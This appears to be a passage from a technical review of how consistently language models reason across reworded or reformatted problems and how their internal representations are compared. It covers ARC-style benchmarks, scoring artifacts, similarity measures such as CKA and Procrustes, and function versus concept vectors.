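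Beger and colleagues tested whether models depend on the digits by replacing them with symbols such as "!" and "&". They used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark ConceptARC resembles. Accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. They suspect that training on such puzzles fitted the model to the usual digits. Grids of punctuation may also be harder for the model to read.

### One rule, several uses

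*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests whether models can use a rule in different ways. It adds five tasks to each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles: write a program for the rule, judge whether five examples follow it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar accuracy on the standard task (about 88% for Claude), but Claude passed all five further tasks for 37.6% of the puzzles, compared with about 58% for Gemini. Kimi K2.5 scored 24 points lower than Claude on the standard task but passed all five further tasks for 38.6% of the puzzles, about the same as Claude.

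As with family consistency, any error counts against a model here, but every model did better than it would have if its errors on the five tasks were independent. The researchers also tested whether using a rule in five ways reveals more failures than repeating one task five times. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had previously passed, the varied tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for the repeated tasks. Without the task of inventing examples, these figures fell to 15.0% and 14.4%, so the benefit of variety may be small.

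*PotARCin* also reports that when a model had written a correct program but failed another task, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. A correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, so this is weaker evidence of self-contradiction than it seems. It would be more useful to know how often a model that has written a correct program fails the other tasks.

Gemini also did not keep its lead on 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand. Claude was best on five of the six measures reported for these puzzles, although it used many more tokens than the other models. No model passed all five tasks on more than 8% of the new puzzles. Gemini's lead on the public puzzles may therefore depend partly on how familiar they were. Beger and colleagues think most of the models had probably seen those puzzles in training.

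*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose weights anyone can download on 1,600 new text puzzles. On the eight concepts about spatial or other relations, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 66.0% and Gemma-4-31B 64.3%. But Gemma was 8 points better at judging whether things are the same or different, and Qwen was 11 points better at telling which of several overlapping objects is on top. These differences are less likely to be due to chance than those in the maze study, because there were 100 puzzles per concept and ten test grids per puzzle.

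Each puzzle's ten test grids follow the same rule. Qwen solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. The grids are new cases rather than equivalent versions of one question, so some may be harder than others. Even so, a correct answer on one grid was weak evidence that Qwen could apply the rule reliably.

Newer releases from the same companies have since replaced all the closed models in these studies, including the relatively recent ones in *PotARCin*, so the exact scores may not hold for the latest models.

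### Altered analogy problems

Sometimes a change to the problems lowers two models' scores equally. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered problems from an earlier study by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which GPT-3 had often matched or beaten people. One type of problem is a three-by-three table of digits with the last entry missing. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols:

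| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank clearly distinguishes people from the models, but it does not clearly distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-4. People did slightly better when the blank was moved. The models may have benefited from having the blank at the end because they are trained to continue text from left to right.

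The two models might still have failed for different reasons. Lewis and Mitchell asked them to say where the blank was in nine simple tables. GPT-4 got all nine right and GPT-3.5 got six, so GPT-3.5 may have misunderstood some of the altered problems. Such comprehension checks take little effort and would have helped in the maze study too.

The researchers also used altered alphabets in problems that involve continuing or repairing a sequence of letters. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with familiar and altered alphabets, but the models' accuracy fell sharply with the altered ones, even though they could usually identify the next letter in an altered alphabet. On harder problems, people also did badly, and the difference between people and models shrank.

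The order of the options affected GPT-4's answers on analogies between stories. In Webb and colleagues' data, it chose the right story in 16 of 18 cases when that story came first and in 11 of 18 when that story came second. All these models are old, and Lewis and Mitchell did not ask them to reason step by step, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

### How much of this is a scoring problem?

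A model that solves a problem but writes the answer in an unexpected form may get no credit. If this happens more often with one version of a question than another, the model will look inconsistent. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that these scoring errors explain much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and answer format but not the question.

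A common scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different templates also rose from 0.30 to 0.92. For maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results without a language model as judge.

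But individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. For GPQA, the figure was 52%. They interpret this as further evidence of stability, but many answers changed between right and wrong even when people did the scoring. Better scoring did not fully stabilise the rankings of similar models either, as the average correlation for the four open-weight models on GPQA was still only 0.50.

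The objection applies to some of the studies above more than others. When Beger and colleagues accepted correct ConceptARC grids in other formats, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, moving it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed at 66.0%. The scores on images did not change, so strict format scoring does not explain the large gap between text and images.

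The maze study is more vulnerable to errors in extracting answers. GPT-5-mini scored 4% on a set of true-or-false questions about distances in 9×9 mazes, where guessing would give about 50%, so many answers were probably missing or unreadable to the scoring program. Li and colleagues' path results may have a similar problem. In Gu and Chen's logic benchmark, the program failed to extract only five answers, all from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so extraction failures can't explain the gaps between GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini.

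Another way to rule out a scoring problem is to compare different kinds of change under the same scoring. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for the same facts about people and things under different names. For example, a question might call Pelé by his full name, Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Switching to an alias or abbreviation changed whether the answer was right more often than a small change in spelling did. The pattern was much the same when the questions were phrased a second way. Since the expected answers and the scoring were the same for all names, faulty scoring is unlikely to explain the difference.

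This still doesn't show that a model stores separate facts under each name. It may know what Pelé did for a living but not know his full name, which would make a question using the full name harder. Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy was related both to how common the name used was and to how often the person or thing was mentioned under any name. This suggests that models don't store facts separately for each name, but don't retrieve them equally well from every name either.

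## Comparing the internal representations of two models

When two models answer reworded questions differently, they may represent the questions differently, or they may represent them alike but use the information differently. To tell these cases apart, researchers record activations from both models, usually ones with publicly available weights, and measure how similar the activations are. The result depends on several choices that a single similarity score does not show.

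### From questions to a score

Both models get the same inputs, and the mix of inputs affects the similarity score. If half are maths problems and half are film reviews, almost any two language models will separate the two kinds in their internal representations. The score will then be high even if the models represent the maths problems quite differently.

The experimenter also has to choose which layers to compare. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer 20 of Qwen has no obvious counterpart in Gemma. Some researchers compare layers at the same relative depth. Others compare every possible pair of layers and report the highest score, which finds similarity wherever it occurs but also makes a high score by chance more likely.

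Many studies use the vector at the last token because language models usually process text from left to right, so only that vector can contain information from the whole question. Matching vectors token by token is difficult because different models often split the same text into different tokens.

The recordings form two tables, X and Y, with a row for each question and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, the experimenter can compare the tables in several ways:

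- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists how far apart each model places every pair of questions, then correlates the two lists. The comparison of monkeys and humans described earlier used this method.
- Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the models' representational similarity matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of questions.
- Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k questions closest to each question in each model, then averages the share of neighbours that the two models have in common.

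The formula for linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two similarity matrices are the same apart from a scaling factor, and 0 if no unit in one model correlates with any unit in the other.

### A worked example

Suppose two models, each with two units, answer four yes-or-no questions. In both models, the first unit encodes the topic, and the output layer produces "yes" if the second unit's activation is positive.

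| Question | Right answer | Model A's activations | Model B's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (maze) | yes | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 (maze) | no | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| 3 (logic) | yes | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| 4 (logic) | yes | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

Both models score 75%, but A gets question 4 wrong and B gets question 3 wrong. Their similarity matrices are:

```
Model A                      Model B
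     1    2    3    4             1    2    3    4
1   10    8   -8  -10        1   10    8  -10   -8
2    8   10  -10   -8        2    8   10   -8  -10
3   -8  -10   10    8        3  -10   -8   10    8
4  -10   -8    8   10        4   -8  -10    8   10
```

The matrices look alike because the topic accounts for most of each entry. The first units match exactly and the second units are uncorrelated, so CKA = 36²/(36² + 4²) ≈ 0.99. The models therefore look almost identical, although the second unit, which determines their answers, encodes something different in each.

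The opposite can happen too. Let A′ be a copy of A in which the second unit is ten times larger and the output layer divides it by ten. A and A′ give the same answer to every question, but their CKA is only 0.20. Other measures give different verdicts on the two pairs:

| Measure | A and B (different answers) | A and A′ (same answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
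| RSA, rank correlation of distances | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, from 0 (identical) to 2 | 0.2 | 0.85 |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combinations of units in each model that correlate best with each other. It gives the same result after any invertible linear change to the activations, such as stretching one unit. The Procrustes method rotates one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Like CKA, it is unaffected by rotating the activations or rescaling them all together, but stretching a single unit changes the result. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which questions are closest to each question, so it stays the same if the distances change but their order doesn't.

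CCA is suitable for testing whether the same information is available to the next layer, because it ignores stretching, which the next layer can undo. CKA is better for testing whether the same information dominates both representations. The proofs discussed earlier imply that neither measure shows whether the models compute the same function.

A score also needs a baseline. Shuffling the questions for one model, so that its activations for question 1 might be paired with the other model's for question 3, shows what score to expect without any real correspondence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA after shuffling n questions:

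√(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1)

PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. It is 1.22 for both A and B, so their shuffled baseline for CKA is 1.22/3 ≈ 0.41. With few questions and widely spread activations, two unrelated models can have a CKA close to 1. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the baseline is k/(n − 1), or 1/3 in this example, however many units the models have.

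Researchers use two other baselines. Retraining a model from another random seed shows how similar models are when they share a design and data. Comparing untrained networks shows how much similarity comes from the design and the questions alone.

### Testing the measures

Because measures can disagree this much, researchers have tested them on networks whose differences were already partly known. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tests whether measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

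The specificity test used BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. A good measure should place layer 7 of one model close to layer 7 of another. A weighted version of CCA instead placed them further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA passed this test, clearly separating layer 7 from layers 4 and 10.

CKA did badly on sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted a representation's principal components (the directions along which activations vary), starting with those that had the least variation. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two seeds. In BERT's last layer, CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The Procrustes distance detected the change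 at about 85%, and weighted CCA at about 55%. CKA misses such changes because the directions with the most variation dominate its score, which is also why it rated A and B as almost identical.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether larger differences in representation go with larger differences in accuracy. These are some of their rank correlations for language models:

| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | Weighted CCA |
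|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS word-overlap sentences | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Number test | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

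No measure was best throughout, but Procrustes was always close to the best. The HANS row uses the 100 BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained, with activations recorded only on ordinary MNLI sentences. Differences in how the models represented familiar sentences were therefore somewhat predictive of their failures on unfamiliar ones. This relationship nearly disappeared for models that also differed in their pretraining, although those models varied less in accuracy, which left less to predict. All these tests compare total accuracy, not individual answers.

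Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, built a broader benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. It has six tests:

- Do less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy?
- Do they go with larger differences in individual predictions?
- Can the measure separate models trained on true labels from models trained on random ones?
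- Can it separate models by how much they rely on a shortcut?
- Can it separate models trained with different amounts of altered data?
- Are neighbouring layers more similar than distant ones?

The shortcut test comes closest to checking whether equally accurate models work alike. The researchers added an artificial clue to the training data. The clue always indicated the correct label for one group of models, was random for another, and was correct for a fixed share of examples for other groups. They then recorded the models' activations on test data with random clues. A good similarity measure should rate two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

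CKA ranked first overall for language, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. It measures nearest-neighbour overlap by dividing the number of neighbours shared by both models by the number found in either. Neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs.

CKA did best overall for language, but it was worse than some other measures at separating the shortcut groups for BERT on film reviews. It scored 0.38, where 1 is perfect, while three neighbour-based measures tied for the best score at 0.64. On the same network design and data, CKA tracked differences in individual predictions fairly well (0.48) but not differences in accuracy (−0.06). A researcher looking for shortcuts in language models should therefore not rely on CKA alone.

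Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, so the groups may not differ internally as intended. The tests also cover only the last hidden layer of classifiers. The language models were BERT, a BERT variant and a model with 1.7 billion parameters, all fine-tuned for classification. The rankings may therefore not hold for large models that generate text.

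### When fitting hides the differences

Some methods fit a map between the two systems and then measure how well one predicts the other. A flexible map usually predicts better, but it can also remove the differences the experimenter wants to find. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using 20 image models and a dataset in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out.

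One study fitted a linear map from the activations of each of 20 models to 4.5 million human choices, and adjusted the randomness of the predictions to match that of the human choices. It then used one model at a time to generate artificial choices and fitted all 20 to those choices from scratch. If predictive accuracy identified the right representation, the model that generated the choices should have predicted them most accurately.

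Even with 4.2 million training examples, the model that had generated the data predicted it best less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, a more typical number for an experiment, it did so less than half the time (guessing would give 5%). The mistakes were also systematic, as a version of CLIP often gave the best predictions for data that other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of features did not help. More restricted maps made the right model easier to identify but predicted the choices less well.

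Avitan and Golan compared models with behaviour, not language models with each other, so their percentages don't apply here. But the same risk applies to stitching and any other comparison that learns a flexible map. If a map from model A's activations predicts model B's activations well, maps from other models might predict them equally well. Including several models would show whether the result is specific to A.

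### Do capable models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. Another is that larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation. If training did push all capable models towards the same representation, models with equally high scores would probably work alike.

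"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 image models by nearest-neighbour overlap. Models that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The paper also compares language models with image models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. It measures how often the captions that a language model places nearest to a given caption belong to the pictures that an image model places nearest to the matching picture. This overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text.

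The overlap was still small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one typical pair with ten neighbours, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues rely mainly on the upward trend, and later researchers have questioned whether that trend is real.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wider layers raise the CKA expected by chance when the number of inputs stays the same. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers, so the highest score among them is more likely to be high by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs repeatedly and finding the highest layer score each time. If τ is the 95th percentile of these shuffled scores, an observed score s becomes

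(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For 204 pairs of language and image models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. They say that the CKA trend disappears, but a correlation of 0.45 suggests that some of it may remain.

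Koepke and colleagues also question the evidence from neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photo of a car may be the only other vehicles. Among millions, the nearest for an image model can be cars in the same pose, while the nearest for a language model are captions about the same make. When the researchers searched 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that the trend levels off for newer language models.

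In reply to both papers, Shi and colleagues agree that searching a larger collection for the same number of neighbours tests finer detail, which explains at least part of the fall. They object to how Gröger and colleagues correct the highest layer score. The shuffled baseline for CKA varies between layers, and the cutoff τ is set by the layer with the highest baseline, which need not be the layer where the models really agree. A larger model with one layer of widely spread activations can therefore lose more of its score than it should. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its baseline is the same for every layer.

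In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any of four model families. But LLaMA-1 had only three sizes in this test, and the trends can also depend on other choices. For the BLOOMZ family at mid-depth, normalising the activations differently changed the correlation from 0.70 to −1.00. Whether models converge on the same overall arrangement is still an open question.

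Most of this evidence compares language models with image models, and two language models should have more in common. Shi and colleagues also compared copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, that differed only in their training seed. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items, the overlap between these copies hardly changed, while the overlap between language and image models fell by about 90%. Retrained copies of a model can therefore share fine detail, but this result doesn't show that language models with different designs and training data do.

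### Shared representations and shared reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, directly compared language models from different families. They ran 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems from four benchmarks and recorded activations at the last token of each question. Their main results are CKA scores averaged over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models. These models' accuracies ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%, so the averages don't show how similar the representations of equally accurate models are.

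The models were more similar on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 solved, than on easy ones, which at least ten solved. CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones. The benchmarks differed, however:

| Benchmark | Hard minus easy CKA |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | +0.007 |
| GSM8K (maths) | −0.122 |

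The pattern is clear in two benchmarks and negligible in HellaSwag. It reverses in maths, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that maths problems have few correct methods, so models that solve them must work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

They also argue that the overall pattern contradicts the Platonic hypothesis. But Huh and colleagues predict that more capable models are more alike, not that a given set of models is most alike on the problems it solves. The pattern and the hypothesis could therefore both be true.

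The difficulty labels may be unreliable too. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 49.4%, less than the much smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which scored 55.0%. This could mean that the scoring program failed to recognise some correct answers, in which case some problems are labelled hard only because their answers are difficult to grade.

Usama and Chang suggest that the pattern arises because the models spread their attention over more of the text on hard problems, which makes their representations less distinctive. In six models, attention tended to be more diffuse on harder problems, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in absolute value. But attention can also spread more widely in longer texts, so the length of the problems might explain part of the correlation.

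The largest difference they report is between stages of processing. They split each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They call this layer the decision point, although a probe that predicts success doesn't show that the model has chosen an answer.

These averages are difficult to reconcile with others in the same paper:

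| Average | CKA |
|---|---|
| Trained models, before the decision point | 0.875 |
| Trained models, after the decision point | 0.274 |
| Trained models, middle layers | 0.944 |
| Trained models, deep layers | 0.917 |
| Trained models, comparison with untrained ones | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

If 0.612 is the average CKA over the whole network, about 44% of the layers must come after the decision point, since 0.56 × 0.875 + 0.44 × 0.274 ≈ 0.61. But then the deep layers should have a low CKA, and the reported value is 0.917. If similarity instead falls sharply only in the last few layers, the average over the whole network should be well above 0.612. The figures must come from different selections of layers or different ways of pairing them, so only figures from the same analysis can safely be compared.

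Untrained models are more alike than trained ones on average (0.864 and 0.612), and nearest-neighbour overlap shows the same pattern (0.592 and 0.435). But the trained models' middle layers, at 0.944, are more alike than the untrained average. Training may therefore make models more similar in the middle of the network and less similar elsewhere. Comparing trained and untrained models layer by layer would show whether it does. Even an untrained network may preserve which words two questions share, which would help explain the high similarity without training.

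Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where a model first turns tokens into vectors, and attribute it to the models' different vocabularies. A simpler explanation may be that every prompt ended with the same token. That token's vector at this layer would then be the same for every question, leaving no variation to compare.

The fall after the decision point may still be real, as 89 of the 91 pairs had a gap of more than 0.40. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason differently, because late layers prepare each model's output for its own vocabulary, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that final representations can differ even when the output probabilities don't.

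### What the ablation can show

Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use information they share. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so it transferred only a little information.

They then removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, or about one out of only 70. On a larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5% of answers changed across eight models, with a range of 3% to 7%.

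Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. The low rates do not establish this. The probe predicts whether a model will be right, not which answer it will give, so a model could lose the information about whether a problem is easy and still solve it. The probe also separates only two outcomes, so it probably relies on a single direction among thousands, and the model may carry the same information in other directions. Finally, the test included only problems the model had answered correctly, most of which were easy for the other models too.

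Switching off single attention heads (separate parts of the attention mechanism) had much larger effects, changing up to 63% of answers in the smallest Qwen model. That figure is for the head with the largest effect, measured on only 30 problems. The result shows that interventions can change these models' answers, but not that the heads carry shared information. Removing a whole head may also disrupt much more than one kind of information.

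The experimenters didn't remove the structure that gives the models a high CKA, so the ablation provides little evidence about whether the models use it. A more direct test would swap the shared part between models, as Grant did with small counting networks.

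## Testing for invariance inside the network

The similarity scores in the last section compare how two models arrange the same questions, each written in one way. They don't show whether either model would represent a rewritten question similarly to the original. Researchers test for this in two ways. One is to check whether a single model's activations group prompts by task or by format. The other is to find changes to the input that barely affect one model's activations and check whether they affect another's.

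### Grouping by concept or by format

To test a single model, an experimenter writes prompts for several concepts in several formats, records a vector for each prompt at the same place in the network, and tabulates how similar every pair of vectors is. A second table, called a design matrix, has a 1 where two prompts share a concept and a 0 where they don't, which is the pattern we would expect if only the concept affected the vectors. The correlation between the two tables is the concept score. To get a format score, the experimenter instead uses a design matrix with a 1 where two prompts share a format.

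Suppose the concepts are antonyms and plurals, and the formats are open questions and multiple choice. Two components of the network, P and Q, each produce two numbers per prompt:

| Prompt | Component P | Component Q |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Antonym, multiple choice | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Plural, open | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Plural, multiple choice | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

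In P, the two open questions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the two antonym prompts have a similarity of −0.8. In Q, the open questions have a similarity of −0.8 and the antonym prompts 0.8. When the scores are calculated with rank correlations, P has a concept score of 0 and a format score of 0.87, while Q has a concept score of 0.87 and a format score of 0.

A low concept score means that the concept isn't the dominant pattern, but it may still be present. In the example, P's second number identifies the concept perfectly in both formats, so a later layer could easily use it. P's concept score is still zero because the format accounts for most of each vector. Subtracting each format's average vector would reveal the concept, since this leaves (0, 1) for both antonym prompts and (0, −1) for both plural prompts.

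### Function vectors and concept vectors

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). It used seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms, causes and effects, and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Every prompt gave a few solved examples followed by a new word, so the model had to infer the relation. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all.

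The researchers gave each attention head a concept score based on its output at the last token. They also measured each head's causal effect by activation patching. A clean prompt might contain the pairs hot–cold and big–small, while a corrupted prompt contains house–cold and eagle–small, which have no relation in common. They replaced a head's output on a corrupted prompt with its average output on clean prompts and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

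A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few heads with the largest causal effects. Earlier researchers had treated it as the model's representation of the task. Opiełka and colleagues instead summed the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores and called the result a concept vector.

Function vectors grouped mainly by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, those from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, while those for the same relation in open and multiple-choice questions had a cosine near zero. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although those from the same type of question still had an average cosine of 0.55. Function vectors from multiple-choice prompts still formed their own group when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the letters alone don't explain the grouping.

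Some of this contrast is built in, because the researchers chose the heads for the concept vectors by how well their outputs grouped by relation. A steering experiment gives more independent evidence. The prompts contained examples of one relation, such as antonyms, and then examples of translation from English to French. Left alone, the models tended to continue translating. The researchers added an antonym vector to the activations and looked at which tokens became more probable. These are the largest increases for the word "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B, in percentage points:

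| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" presumably begin French words for "sweet". The function vectors therefore encoded the language and layout of the prompts they came from, while the concept vectors had much the same effect whatever their source.

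This example is one word, but across all four models, the effects of concept vectors also depended less on the source format than those of function vectors. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts steered Spanish prompts towards Spanish antonyms, so they don't simply promote English words. However, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. They chose the strength of the intervention and the number of heads using antonym prompts in all formats, so antonyms may be a favourable case.

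### Invariance and causal influence

The heads with the largest causal effects were rarely those with the highest concept scores. The table shows how many heads appeared near the top of both rankings. The last column is the overlap expected for two random lists of 100 heads.

| Model | Heads in the model | In both top 20s | In both top 100s | Expected by chance (top 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
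| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The rankings don't agree at the top, as they should if the same heads did both jobs. This doesn't mean that the two properties exclude each other, because two random lists of 20 from 5,120 heads would almost never overlap, and the overlap among the top 100 was about three to seven times that expected by chance. The overlap further down the lists matters less, because only a few heads had a measurable causal effect.

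Because patching within a single format might have favoured format-specific heads, Opiełka and colleagues also copied outputs between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. In each of the six combinations, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the original function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. This result is more convincing for copying into open questions, where the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 12 to 41 points. In multiple-choice prompts, the best head raised it by only 1 or 2 points, so the rankings there mean little.

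One of these results suggests that function vectors may be less format-specific than they look. Copying a head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open English ones raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 points, although the function vectors for the two formats are nearly orthogonal. Contrary to what Opiełka and colleagues argue, this orthogonality doesn't rule out a shared concept that a linear function could read in both formats. The vectors (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) have a cosine of only 0.1, but their third number is the same. Function vectors could contain a small shared part of this kind, and it might cause some of the increase.

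Invariance and causal influence still need separate tests, because neither implies the other. Later layers may not use an invariant head's output, just as a network can contain a world model that it does not use. A model with highly invariant concept vectors could therefore still contradict itself. A model can also answer correctly and consistently in every format while using a different function vector for each.

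Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for why a model would have concept vectors that it hardly seems to use. The concept heads might detect the relation and pass this information to the function heads, which carry out the task. Or the concept heads might be a backup that matters only when the usual mechanism fails. Switching off the function heads, and then both sets together, would help distinguish these explanations.

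### Task representations shared across prompts

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found heads that the model uses and that behave similarly across different kinds of prompt. They studied 13 models, and their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") with examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Some heads' outputs, when converted into words, described the task instead of giving the answer, with words such as "cities" for capitals and "opposite" for antonyms. The researchers call these lexical task heads. Averaged over 17 simple tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples.

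The criterion was lenient, however. A head qualified if at least one of its ten most strongly promoted words described the task on at least 10% of prompts. Similar tasks also shared many heads, so two prompts that use the same heads may not evoke the same task.

Patching gives stronger evidence. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over one kind of prompt, scaled them up and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had answered incorrectly. Accuracy improved by similar amounts whether the outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The lexical task heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

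Yang, Li and colleagues also use these heads to explain why models answer inconsistently. Accuracy on antonyms varied up to fourfold between prompts. The heads' outputs were stronger on prompts the model answered correctly, and scaling up the outputs corrected some failures. A model might therefore fail on a rewording because it activates the right task too weakly, rather than because it stores a separate version of the task for each wording. Cosine similarity could miss this because it ignores vector length.

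These results are compatible with those of Opiełka and colleagues. Here, instructions and examples both led to the same one-word answer, whereas their sharpest break in function vectors was between open questions and multiple choice, which require different kinds of answer. The two research teams also looked for different heads. Yang, Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even function vectors come from mostly different heads for instructions and examples. So whether a task representation is invariant depends on which part of the network one examines and how much the format changes.

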